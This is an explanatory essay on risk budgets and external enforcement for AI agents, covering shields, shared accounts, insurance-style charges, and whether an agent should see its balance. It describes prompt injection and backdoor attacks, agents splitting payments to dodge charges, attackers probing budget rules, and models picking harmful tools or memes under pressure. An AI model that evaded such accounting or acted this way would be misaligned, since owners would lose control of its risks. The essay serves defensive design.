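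Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that obeys the shield and depends only on the state and the allowance meets the overall limit. If β is exact, the best such policy is also the best safe policy for the original problem. They tested the method on grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training, which Sauté could not guarantee, and it outperformed two methods that limit average cost. It usually learned a little more slowly than an agent with no safety limit. The main drawback is that the designer must know the probabilities that govern safety before training starts.

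*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner called RAMCP for agents that cannot fully observe their situation. Failure means ending with a total payoff below a set target. Before each action, RAMCP divides the permitted risk of failure among the observations that might follow, and the share for the actual observation becomes the new limit. It also subtracts each reward from the target and rescales the rest for discounting, so the agent carries both a payoff still to earn and a permitted chance of missing it. If RAMCP cannot find a way to stay within the limit, it reports this and takes the least risk it can from then on.

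RAMCP chooses actions at random with calculated probabilities, as the ten-job agent does with its last 1.2%. In a maze with a 41% risk limit, it averaged 1,167 points, compared with 645 for a version that had to choose one definite action each time.

### How reliable the probabilities are

All these guarantees depend on the risk estimates. The owner of the ten-job agent can get a reasonable estimate from records, since 400 past fast jobs would usually give the accident rate to within about three percentage points. If the true rate is 15% instead of the estimated 10%, two fast jobs carry a 28% chance of an accident, not 19%. The owner could not detect this error from the account, because it falls by the estimated risk whether or not an accident happens. To detect it, the owner would have to compare the number of accidents over many runs with the number predicted.

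Very small probabilities are much harder to check. An engineer would need about 600 billion trials without a disaster to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that an action has less than a five-in-a-trillion chance of causing one. Engineers cannot collect such a record for a disaster that would end the world.

The proposer of the risk contracts answered this objection by arguing that an upper bound is enough. Rocket engineers, for example, calculate failure rates for components and use them to decide how many backups to install. Critics replied that such calculations cover only the dangers included in the model. They cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed even though its models had estimated its risk as low.

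The critics have the stronger argument when the allowance is tiny. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, the action has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world. This possibility alone adds a risk of one in a billion, which is 200 times the whole allowance. Backups do not help if the same mistake affects all of them. A probability budget is more credible for failures that are common enough to measure, or for machines whose parts engineers can test separately.

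### Enforcing the average

Even with perfect estimates, an agent can cheat by changing how it divides its risk budget between possible outcomes after it learns which one occurred. The agent that was waiting to hear about urgent jobs could accept a 20% chance of an accident if they are urgent and no chance if they are not, which gives an overall chance of 10%. If it accepts 20% in both cases, the overall chance doubles. An observer of one run cannot detect this, because a 20% risk in that run would have been within the budget if the agent had planned to take no risk in the other case.

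*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem affects any shield that can judge an agent only by its history. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two places, each with a safe action and a fatal one that always causes failure. The limit is a 50% chance of failure. A policy meets this limit if it takes the fatal action only after heads, or only after tails. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must therefore permit the fatal action in both places, which means it also permits a policy that takes the fatal action after either result and always fails.

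A safe shield must therefore block some policies that would have been safe. One solution is to commit in advance, for example by permitting the fatal action only after heads. Heck and colleagues also test a *pessimistic* shield, based on the worst case for what the agent would do in other futures, and an *optimistic* one, based on the best case. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed no more than a shield that blocks all avoidable risk, while the optimistic one blocked only a few plainly dangerous actions. The optimistic shield also does not guarantee that risk stays within the limit.

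Like any ceiling on single actions, a shield that applies the same threshold separately in each state does not limit the total risk of the run. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a threshold and acknowledges that the agent may still reach a state where no action meets it. The shield then permits only actions nearly as safe as the safest one available.

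The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues enforces the average because the agent must state its allowances before it learns the outcome, and the shield checks them against probabilities the agent did not supply. If the agent could revise its allowances afterwards, or supply the probabilities itself, it could give itself a generous allowance whatever the outcome.

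## The case for keeping the account outside the agent

An agent that sets its own risk charges can stay within any budget by charging itself too little. Some researchers therefore want separate software, which the agent cannot alter, to set the charge for each action, track the remaining budget and block any action that would exceed it. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues already works partly this way.

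Keeping the account outside the agent matters even if the agent is honest. Language-model agents read web pages, emails and files, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, which is called *prompt injection*. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to send money may also obey one to restore its balance. If separate software holds the balance, the attacker can change what the agent tries to do, but not how much of its risk budget is left.

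Agents also misjudge budgets when no attacker is involved. *BAGEN* reports tests of five leading models in four environments. In all twenty combinations, the models underestimated the tokens, money or time they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Each model received a summary of what it had used so far, so the tests show that models forecast badly but don't show whether they can keep a running total. The results are therefore a stronger argument against letting an agent estimate its own charges than against letting it subtract charges from its budget.

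Where a limit is enforced also matters. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of language-model agents overrunning their budgets, notes that misbehaving code can always get around a limit in the user's own software, but not a cap that the model's provider enforces on its servers.

### Checking the bad tail of each step

Pan and colleagues built an outside account for a single agent's workflow. Fixed rules and a language model's rating determine the charges. The account records the user's request, everything the agent has read or produced, and the total charged so far. The default budget is 20.

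The rules sort the tool into one of four risk levels, with base charges of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12, and multiply the base by 0.8 if the step only reads data or by 2.2 if it is irreversible. Contacting someone outside the organisation or handling personal data raises the charge further. The budget has room for fifty reads of a harmless file, at a charge of 0.4 each, but only one irreversible deletion, at a charge of at least 13.2. The language model's rating then adjusts the charge.

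The agent's output can vary, so the software samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action, prices each one and sorts the charges from lowest to highest. It then calculates a *spectral risk measure*, an average that gives more weight to worse outcomes:

M = sum from k = 190 to 200 of w(k) × c(k), where w(k) is proportional to e^(k/200)

Here c(k) is the kth lowest charge, and the weights add up to 1. Only the eleven highest charges have nonzero weights, and the largest of these weights is 5% above the smallest. M is therefore very close to the plain average of those eleven charges, which is roughly the conditional value-at-risk.

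Suppose the agent has 6 units left, and a proposed action costs 1 in 189 of the samples and 7 in the other eleven. The average charge is only 1.33, but M is 7, so the action does not fit. The software does one of three things:

- If M is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead.
- If M equals the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and the workflow then stops.
- If M is above the remaining budget, the software rejects the step, returns to the situation before it and has the agent choose a different action. After about three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the workflow.

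Even by the software's own risk values, this does not strictly cap the total, because M is an average of bad outcomes and the actual charge can be higher than M.

Pan and colleagues compared the system with eleven other defences on three sets of security and safety tasks (Agent Security Bench, Agent-SafetyBench and AgentDojo). The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on Agent Security Bench, averaged over four large models.

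| Attack | No defence | Best rival | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection, through outside content | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor (a hidden trigger) | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

The agents' success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 61.8% to 63.6%. On AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 3.9% of the time, down from 47.5%. On Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 0.625 to 0.908.

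Removing the budget weakened the defence the most. Direct attacks then succeeded 85.5% of the time on average, more often than with no defence at all. When the software checked the average charge instead of the tail, they succeeded 78.9% of the time. Without the unequal weights, they succeeded 62.5% of the time. That increase over the full defence is hard to explain when the weights differ by only 5%, so the test may have changed something else as well.

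These results show that a shared budget helps, but nearly half of direct attacks still succeeded. The risk scores also depend partly on a language model's judgement. Pan and colleagues found that random errors in 10% of the scores barely affected attack success, though success on ordinary tasks fell to 59.4%. But an attacker would cause errors deliberately, by looking for wording that makes a dangerous step seem harmless. The system also needs 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent, mainly for the sampling.

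Software can count an agent's actions instead of judging them. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) describe a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. Their software counts the agent's tool calls, its calls that change data or contact other people, and its tokens. It compares each count with the 95th percentile from harmless runs of similar tasks. Before the task starts, a language model also turns the user's request into fixed limits, such as three emails at most, and the software blocks any call that breaks one. On the hardest of four benchmarks, this reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it reduced the rate to at most 1.4%.

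The limits based on past runs are much softer than a budget. When a count exceeds its limit, the agent has to reconsider, and the limit then rises by half. After three interruptions, the limit is 3.4 times its original level, so a persistent agent can get past it.

Some outside monitors keep no budget. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the danger of each step from the agent's history, then allows, holds or blocks it. In a live test, the system had a safety rate of 72.92% and kept 90.38% of task utility. Its risk score gives less weight to older warning signs, so restrictions can ease for an agent that spaces out its risky steps, whereas a spent budget stays spent until someone refills it.

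### Insuring each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies methods from insurance to a single agent. The agent has no passwords for the database or payment system and can only propose actions. For each proposal, software outside the agent calculates a charge for the extra loss the action might cause compared with a fixed safe alternative, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. If the charge fits within the remaining budget, the software reserves that amount and issues a permit for that exact action. It checks the permit again just before execution, in case the data have changed. If the charge exceeds the remaining budget, the software carries out the safe alternative or asks a person.

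Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that this procedure keeps the total increase in risk within the starting budget with probability at least 1 − δ, provided there is at least that probability that every quote covers the true increase in risk. Each quote has to fit the remaining budget, so the quotes for all permitted actions add up to at most the starting budget. The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows directly from the assumption about the quotes.

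Chen's system does not return unused money to the budget. In the ten-job example, a fast job has a 10% chance of causing one unit of damage, so a quote that covers the damage with 95% confidence must be one unit. With a budget of one unit, the agent could do only one fast job, even if that job caused no damage, and would earn 11 points. If the software returned the unit after each fast job that caused no damage, the agent could earn 16.51 points on average.

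In a live test, three language models each worked on two database tasks, five times per task. With a risk budget of 500, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs. The risk charges for the harmful actions were far above 500, so this result shows that the software enforces its charges but doesn't show whether they are right. A budget of 6,500 was enough to cover deleting a table, which carried a charge of about 6,359. Two of the models deleted it in all five runs, and the third did so in two of five.

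Chen also tested ways to avoid charges. The software quoted 675 for a $500 refund and blocked it on a budget of 500. But ten $50 coupons went through free, because each was too small to incur a charge. Chen's solution is to price the total paid so far, E:

Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0)

The software then charges each payment the amount by which it raises Φ. However the agent divides $500, the charges add up to Φ(500) − Φ(0) = 675. This rule alone would still allow seven coupons before the balance was too low for the eighth, so the software also calculates the charge for the whole set before paying any of it. The method works only within one account. Chen warns that an agent might still avoid charges by spreading payments over several sessions, companies or other agents.

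### One balance for many agents

Separate accounts can fail even when every agent is honest. Suppose ten agents each do one of the ten jobs, and their owner can tolerate one unit of damage in total. If each agent has its own budget of one unit, all ten can work fast, and the group has a 26% chance of two or more accidents.

With a shared account, an agent must reserve the unit before it works fast. If all the jobs run at once, only one agent can reserve it, and the group earns 11 points. If the jobs run one after another and each agent returns the unit after a clean job, the group earns the same 16.51 points as a single agent under a hard limit. A shared account therefore restricts agents most when they act at the same time.

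Mohammadi, working with Laurent Bindschaedler, proposes an account of this kind, called an *irreversibility budget*. The charge for an action is a high percentile of the loss that would remain after refunds, repairs and other remedies. A cancelled draft order therefore costs much less than a signed long-term contract. There is a separate account for each agent, for the workflow it belongs to and for the *tenant*, the organisation that owns the agents. Each action goes through up to three steps:

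1. **Reserve.** The software adds the charge to the accounts at all three levels, or denies the action if any of them would go over its limit.
2. **Confirm.** Once the action takes effect, the reserved amount counts as spent.
3. **Cancel.** If the action does not happen, or a remedy succeeds, the software returns the amount.

Reserving part of the risk budget before acting stops two agents from spending the same part. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes similar reservations for computing resources and gives another reason to reserve first. If the accounting fails after an action has affected the outside world, correcting the account does not undo the action. When the outcome is unknown, that system charges the full reserved amount.

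*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a simpler budget for military agents. Each action receives a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). When an agent's total reaches a limit set by its commander, it must stop and ask for new authorisation. In a worked example, eight drones each have a budget of 5.0 but a collective budget of 25.0, so they cannot all use their full allowances.

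The proposal has no experimental support, and its scores measure irreversibility, not harm. Authorising the release of a weapon scores 1, so an agent with a budget of 5.0 could authorise five releases before this rule stopped it. Sahoo also puts the running total in the agent's own tool-use module, although the proposal requires officials to verify that nothing can bypass the limit.

### Fifty agents that buy at once

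Mohammadi tested the shared account in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Their company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 per period, and each agent may spend up to $50,000 on an order. Partway through the period, a price alert makes every agent a hundred times more likely to buy, and the effect lasts for 50 of the 1,000 time steps. The company loses an average of 25% of an order's value, but the software charges the account 52%, the 95th percentile of the loss.

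When each agent had only its own limit, losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the company's limit and averaged 0.48 times it. The 0.48 is the average loss divided by the charge (25/52), so a fully used budget still leaves about half the company's limit unused.

Separate limits were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the limit with two hundred agents and 48 times with a thousand. With the shared budget, losses stayed near 0.48 times the limit at every size. The figure of 48 is partly a result of the simulation keeping the limit at $250,000 while the number of agents rose twentyfold. A real company would probably raise its limit as it bought more, but it would have to notice the growth, and checks on individual orders would not reveal it.

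The shared budget also limited an attack in which agents working together split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. Separate limits let the whole amount through, and losses reached 3.9 times the limit. The shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the attacker split the orders. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget cut this to $200,000. A *circuit breaker*, which stops all purchases once observed losses reach the limit, was less effective than charging in advance. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when information about them arrived instantly, and 2.2 times when it arrived 50 steps late.

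### The cost in refused work

The main drawback of this safety was that fewer purchases went through during the rush. The shared budget allowed all routine purchases before the price alert, but only 14% of the purchases the alert triggered. Once the agents had used up the budget, even routine purchases had to wait for a refill.

A larger budget allows more actions but uses up the safety margin. When Mohammadi doubled the budget, losses exceeded the company's limit in 33% of runs. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of routine purchases.

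Two other changes recovered some of the lost work. A malfunctioning workflow could use up the budget that others needed, which left a workflow that was working properly with only 48% of its purchases. Capping each workflow at 60% of the total budget raised this to 89%. Allowing up to 50 separately approved purchases per period restored activity after the rush to 93% and added $75,000 of recorded risk.

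Refills also help attackers who can wait. When the budget reset each period, an attack spread over three periods completed 72% of its purchases, so the refill period matters as much as the size of the budget.

### Declared charges and real losses

An outside account limits the total charges it records, but real losses stay within that limit only if the charges are accurate. Mohammadi measured how often real losses exceeded the limit when the charges were inaccurate.

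| Charges | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0% |
| Half the correct amount | 32% |
| False labels that describe final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same event, with new prices after five time steps | 39% |

Halving the charges has almost the same effect as doubling the budget. In both cases, using the full budget leads to average losses of 0.96 times the limit, so ordinary variation pushes many runs over the limit.

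The shared event is more dangerous because it makes every charge too low at the same time. The average loss rises to 75% of an order's value while the charge stays at 52%, so a budget spent entirely on such orders would lead to losses of 1.44 times the limit. Updating the charges helps only if it happens almost immediately. With a delay of ten steps, the new charges were no better than the old ones because most of the losses had already occurred.

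To guard against false labels, a trusted registry assigns each action's type from the tool, the request and later receipts, and the software charges anything it does not recognise at the highest matching rate. The 77% figure shows how much depends on that registry. Its maintainers could also have reasons to keep rates low, as banks can when their own models determine how much capital they must hold.

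Charging too much is safer, but at four times the correct charge, agents completed only 5% of their proposed purchases by value. An owner would notice that quickly, whereas charges that are too low cause no visible problem until losses occur.

Real agents sometimes act together. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that when agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same action in the outside world. The benchmark's designers planted those instructions to test agents, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such events happen in ordinary use. But it shows that a fleet can fail together, and an account that assigns risk to each action separately will then underestimate the total risk.

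An account can't deduct risk for an action that bypasses it. Chen acknowledges that the insurance system offers no protection if an attacker steals passwords or takes over the software that carries out the actions. The owner therefore has to close every other route to the database or payment system, as well as keep the agent away from the account.

### Whether the agent should see its balance

If outside software enforces the limit, the limit holds even when the agent cannot see its balance. Suppose the ten-job agent knows nothing about its budget and tries to do every job fast. The software allows this until the first accident, then makes the agent work safely. The agent still averages 16.51 points, the highest average any policy can earn under the hard limit.

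This works because the agent has no reason to save its budget. Suppose instead that the last job is worth 21 points when done fast. An agent that knows its budget would do nine jobs safely and the last one fast, for 30 points. An agent that doesn't know its budget would probably have an accident before the last job, and would average 23.9 points. Both stay within the limit, so the 6.1-point difference comes entirely from hiding the budget from the agent.

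An agent that cannot see its balance may also run out of budget halfway through a task, such as moving a database. *BAGEN* gives indirect evidence that agents can use information about their balance. Stopping a run when the model predicted that it could not finish saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without this information, agents may keep proposing actions that have no chance of approval. In Chen's live test with a budget of 500, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further actions that carried a charge after the first refusal.

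Showing the agent its balance also creates risks. An attacker who controls the agent can choose actions that just fit within the remaining budget, or deliberately use up the budget to stop other work. If the agent can also see how the software sets the deduction for each action, the attacker can look for actions whose deductions are too small. Under Sahoo's proposal, agents must show operators how much of the budget their plans would use, but designers may hide or randomly vary some of the thresholds to make them harder for adversaries to exploit.

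The balance is also hard to keep secret, because the agent learns from every refusal that its balance is lower than the risk charge for that action. In Chen's system, getting a quote doesn't reduce the balance, so an agent that knew the charges could estimate its balance by asking for actions with increasingly high charges.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent see its balance and the charge for each action it proposes, but keep the rules that set the charges secret. A hard cap on declared charges works even when the agent can see these figures, but mistakes in the charges are easier to exploit if an attacker can study the rules. The compromise would be less attractive if seeing the balance led agents to take worse risks within the cap.

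## Whether a visible balance makes agents take worse risks

An agent that can see its remaining risk budget may treat it as an entitlement and try to use all of it, even though the owner meant it as a limit. An employee does something similar when booking a more expensive hotel because the travel allowance covers it.

A visible balance could distort an agent's choices in three ways. The agent may *spend down* its budget just before the run ends, accepting risks that bring almost no benefit because the unused part is about to expire. Earlier in the run, it may be too cautious, turning down worthwhile risks to save budget for later. Both distortions arise because the value of a unit of budget changes during the run. The agent may also become reckless when its balance is low, because it does not bear losses beyond that balance.

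### What a unit of budget is worth

Suppose the ten-job agent is under a hard limit of one unit and has had no accident so far. If n ordinary jobs are still to come after the current one, the unit's shadow price is 10 × (1 − 0.9^n) points. Going fast now carries a 10% chance of losing the unit, so it is worthwhile only if the current job offers a gain of more than

0.1 × 10 × (1 − 0.9^n) = 1 − 0.9^n

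| Jobs still to come | Shadow price of the unit | Smallest gain worth the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.13 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 4.69 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | Any gain at all |

At the first job, the agent should accept the usual gain of 1 but turn down a gain of 0.5. At the last job, it should accept a 10% chance of a unit of damage for a gain of 0.01, because an unspent unit has no value after the run ends.

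Whether these choices are mistakes depends on how bad damage is for the owner. If each unit does three points of harm and the owner could tolerate several, a fast job is worth its risk whenever the gain is above 0.3. The agent then turns down some gains the owner would want when four or more jobs are still to come, and accepts some the owner would not want when three or fewer are. If a second unit of damage would be intolerable, the early caution is justified because the agent is protecting an allowance it may need, but accepting those small gains near the end is still a mistake.

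A larger balance makes the agent less cautious. With two units left at the first job, losing one lowers its later score by only 2.25 points on average, and the smallest gain worth the risk falls from 0.61 to 0.23.

The timing effect occurs only when the agent has a balance and knows when the run will end. With the fixed penalty on risk that designers use for average limits, the smallest gain worth a risk is the same at every job. The same is true if the agent has a balance but can't tell when the run will end. For example, if each job has a 10% chance of being the last, the unit is always worth 4.74 points after the current job, and the agent should go fast for any gain above 0.47 points.

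### When there is little left to lose

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent whose rewards and losses go into a single balance b. If a loss exceeds the balance, the balance drops to zero and the run ends. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, and the best total it can expect from step t onward is the highest value, over its possible actions, of

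E[max(−b, R)] + (sum over next balances b′ above zero of P(b′) × v(t+1, b′))

R is the reward from the current step and v(t+1, b′) is the best expected total from the next step. The term on the left is the *limited liability* term, since the agent never loses more than b, however large the real loss. It encourages risky actions. The other term is the *survival* term, which encourages safe actions because it counts future rewards only if the agent is still running.

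The main example is an AI assistant whose balance is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10 points and a neutral one adds 1. A dissatisfied user subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, highly detailed one. The table shows the average reward for each action, first in full and then as the assistant counts it when it has a balance of 10 and one step left.

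| Action | Possible results | True average | Average with a balance of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant gives the extreme one. It treats losses of 20 and 100 as the same loss of 10, so it chooses the answer that fails less often. At the last step, the extreme answer is better for the assistant at any balance below 50.

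The theorems in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' paper describe when each kind of behaviour occurs. If the balance is large enough, the agent picks the action with the highest true average. In the assistant example, 100 points for each remaining step is always enough, because no run of bad luck could use up the balance. If the balance is small and many steps remain, the agent prefers the action most likely to keep it running, as long as the survival advantage is large enough relative to the reward given up. If the balance is small and the end is near, the agent prefers the action with the best successes, weighted by how likely they are, and ignores how bad the failures would be.

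This last theorem's condition is sufficient but can be far stricter than necessary. At the final step, it guarantees the extreme answer only for balances up to 0.5, although direct calculation gives the same choice for balances up to 50. The theorems are therefore better for explaining why an agent turns reckless than for predicting exactly when.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also calculated the best policies for the assistant, a random problem with ten actions, and a gambling game. In all three, an agent with a small balance and few steps left scored higher than one that always took the action with the best true average. The extra score came entirely from losses that the agent did not have to count. On the assistant and random problems, agents with small balances and long horizons scored lower because they had to play safe. In one set of calculations, the risky action dropped out of the best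 policy somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

The researchers then gave the gambling game to five language models. A model has $1 and chooses each round between a sure dollar and an even chance of winning or losing $10. It stops playing if it runs out of money. With three rounds left, gambling first leads to an average final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar. The three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) all gambled. The two models without extended reasoning took the dollar, as did the reasoning models when told to answer quickly. With ten rounds left, every model took the dollar.

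Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as qualitative only. The prompt also told the models to maximize expected returns, so the reasoning models answered correctly. Still, the test shows a model that calculates well can find and use limited liability without any hint of it.

Their balance differs from a safety budget because rewards refill it, as profits refill an investor's cushion under drawdown control, so a gambler who wins $10 can safely keep playing. The ten-job agent has no such reason to gamble, because points do not restore its budget. Their system also lets the agent take actions whose losses exceed the balance. A safety budget can rule these out by checking an action's worst outcome before the agent takes it, as in the tests of Hsieh and of Castellano and colleagues.

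Limited liability returns if the owner's software only stops the run after the budget is gone. Suppose the agent can choose between two fast methods on the last job. One gains 1 point with a 10% chance of one unit of damage, and the other gains 2 points with a 10% chance of 100 units. An accident with either method ends a run that was about to end anyway, so the agent picks the more destructive one.

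### Fixed penalties after an overdraft

Some learning methods have a similar gap once the agent exceeds its limit. Sauté reinforcement learning, for example, then replaces the reward at every step with a fixed penalty, −n, however far the agent has overspent.

Suppose the ten-job agent has overdrawn its budget by the end of job four. It will now score −n on each of the last six jobs, whether it does them safely or fast and however many more accidents it has. Its score gives it no reason to prefer the safe option, so its behaviour on those jobs depends on incidental effects of training. If the designer subtracts n from the usual reward instead of replacing that reward with −n, the agent has a reason to do all six jobs fast, because it still earns the extra points for speed and further damage doesn't lower its score. In both versions, an agent that can end the run early has a reason to do so,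 which may be dangerous if the task is half finished.

The penalty also deters a first overdraft less as the run goes on, because fewer steps remain on which to impose it. If n is 5 and the penalty starts at the job after the accident, an agent with an empty balance does best to work safely through job eight and do the last two jobs fast. A larger n would prevent this at job nine but not at job ten, because no later step remains to penalize.

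Trained agents do sometimes go over budget. A designer can still give them a reason to avoid further damage by penalizing each unit past the limit. With any penalty above 10 points per unit, the ten-job agent should work safely however far over budget it is. The Huber potential of Yu and colleagues works this way, since further damage always adds to the penalty.

### Investors and government agencies

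A well-known finance model shows how a risk limit can make the worst losses larger. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) consider an investor who must keep the chance of ending below a floor to at most α, such as 1%. The investor can trade continuously and in effect buy insurance against any market outcome. Insurance costs most for the worst outcomes, when money is scarce.

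The limit restricts only how often the investor ends below the floor, so the cheapest way to comply is to leave the worst outcomes, with a total probability of α, uninsured. The investor insures moderately bad outcomes just enough to finish at the floor. Paying for that insurance leaves less money for both the good outcomes and the worst ones, so large losses are larger than they would have been without the limit.

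The investor may also take extra risks partway through. When the market is near the boundary between insured and uninsured outcomes, the investor holds a larger share of wealth in risky assets than someone with no limit would. A large holding of shares offers a good chance of bringing wealth back up to the floor, and if the bet fails, the investor ends up with an outcome that the limit allows anyway.

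Basak and Shapiro compare this limit on the probability of losses with a limit on their expected size, weighted by the price of insurance. With a floor at 90% of starting wealth, losses in the worst outcomes are often two to ten times as large under the limit on probability as under the limit on size, but only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. Most of the gap between the two rules therefore comes from the limit on size reducing the worst losses.

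This result is about a rational investor in a model and is not evidence about how people behave. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, connects it to psychology. In the paper's model of a whole market, limits of this kind usually make prices calmer, but in very bad conditions the regulated investors switch to a gambling strategy. The paper points out that people who strongly dislike losses tend to do the same, taking care to stay above a reference point but making risky bets to recover once they fall below it.

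*Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* makes the main reply, which is that these models set the limit once, while trading firms keep recalculating it. A trader under a recalculated limit always takes less risk than one without a limit. The reply is persuasive about risk at any one moment, but each recalculation gives the trader a new allowance, so the total risk can still grow, as it does when an owner restores an agent's full allowance after every clean job.

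Evidence of spending down comes from real organizations. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) studied 14.6 million purchases by the US federal government from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Most agencies lose any money they have not committed by the end of the financial year. The last week of the year accounted for 8.7% of spending, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

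Their explanation closely matches the shadow-price calculation. An agency does not know what it will need later, so it holds money back early in the year. If no urgent need arises, it spends the reserve at the end of the year on whatever is available, even if that benefits the public less than it costs them.

The quality of purchases also fell. Liebman and Mahoney examined 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion, using scores that combined officials' assessments with records of cost and delay. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score. So the surge was not just a habit of signing good contracts in September.

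In the model, the agency spends its reserve simply because it gets no benefit from returning the money, and an AI agent likewise gets no benefit from leaving part of an expiring budget unused. The comparison is imperfect because officials may also fear that an unspent budget will lead to a smaller one next year, and the ten-job agent has no later budget to protect. However, the model's result does not depend on that fear.

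### Tests of language models

The agents in these calculations maximize an expected total. Language models increasingly behave this way when asked about gambles. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choices between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 sure tokens, which is cautious, while GPT-5.6 treated it as worth 9.49, which the paper classifies as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and Opus 5.5 often refused to gamble at all.

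A model that maximizes expected value would likely spend down its budget near the end of an episode if its instructions place no value on what is left. But Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's answers to questions about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a balance and a threshold for elimination. Each agent repeatedly chose an internet meme to post, and earned or lost points according to simulated votes. Some memes were harmful, with slurs, mockery of disabled people or invented claims about public figures. When the agents had to reach a target to stay in the game, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 39% to 61%.

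The rate of harmful choices rose from the first round and showed no clear trend after that. If the agents had been responding to their balance, as in the theory of limited liability, their choices should have changed as they gained or lost points. This suggests that the threat of elimination mattered more than the size of the balance. Sakib and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the elimination rule, though the high-pressure version also changed the target and the wording.

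A personal stake does not explain the harmful choices either. Three of the models chose harmful memes more often when they advised a client than when they invested for themselves, by an average of 9.1 points.

Pressure from deadlines and scarce resources has a similar effect. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same task and warned them not to use the harmful one. Models chose the harmful tool more often as the pressure increased, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of cases under pressure. But the safe tool always returned an error, so the results show how readily a model abandons a safe method that keeps failing. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a falling balance when the safe method works.

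*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes an older simulation in which agents had energy that ran down. One agent with very little left attacked another and gave this as the reason. Other agents, sent to fetch treasure, hesitated at the edge of a poisonous area. These examples resemble recklessness and excess caution, but agents that run out of energy die, whereas an agent that runs out of risk budget can usually continue safely.

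The closest test of how models manage a visible balance limits computation instead of harm. In *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), agents had six problems to solve with one shared allowance of actions, and a running reminder showed how many they had used and how many were left. To find out how well each model could have done, Wang and colleagues also gave it the problems one at a time and worked out the best way to divide the allowance.

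When the allowance was 20% of what a model would naturally use, four of the six models missed problems they could have solved within it most often because they had used the actions on other problems. At 80%, the most common reason for four of the six was stopping after partial progress, which explained 67% of such misses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These models often stopped too soon, with actions left, whereas a model that treated its balance as an entitlement would have kept working. A visible balance therefore does not automatically lead an agent to use it all. The models also rarely adjusted their plans well, and two of the six never substantially changed strategy in response to what they had learned during a run. The shadow-price calculation may therefore describe an ideal agent better than it describes current ones.

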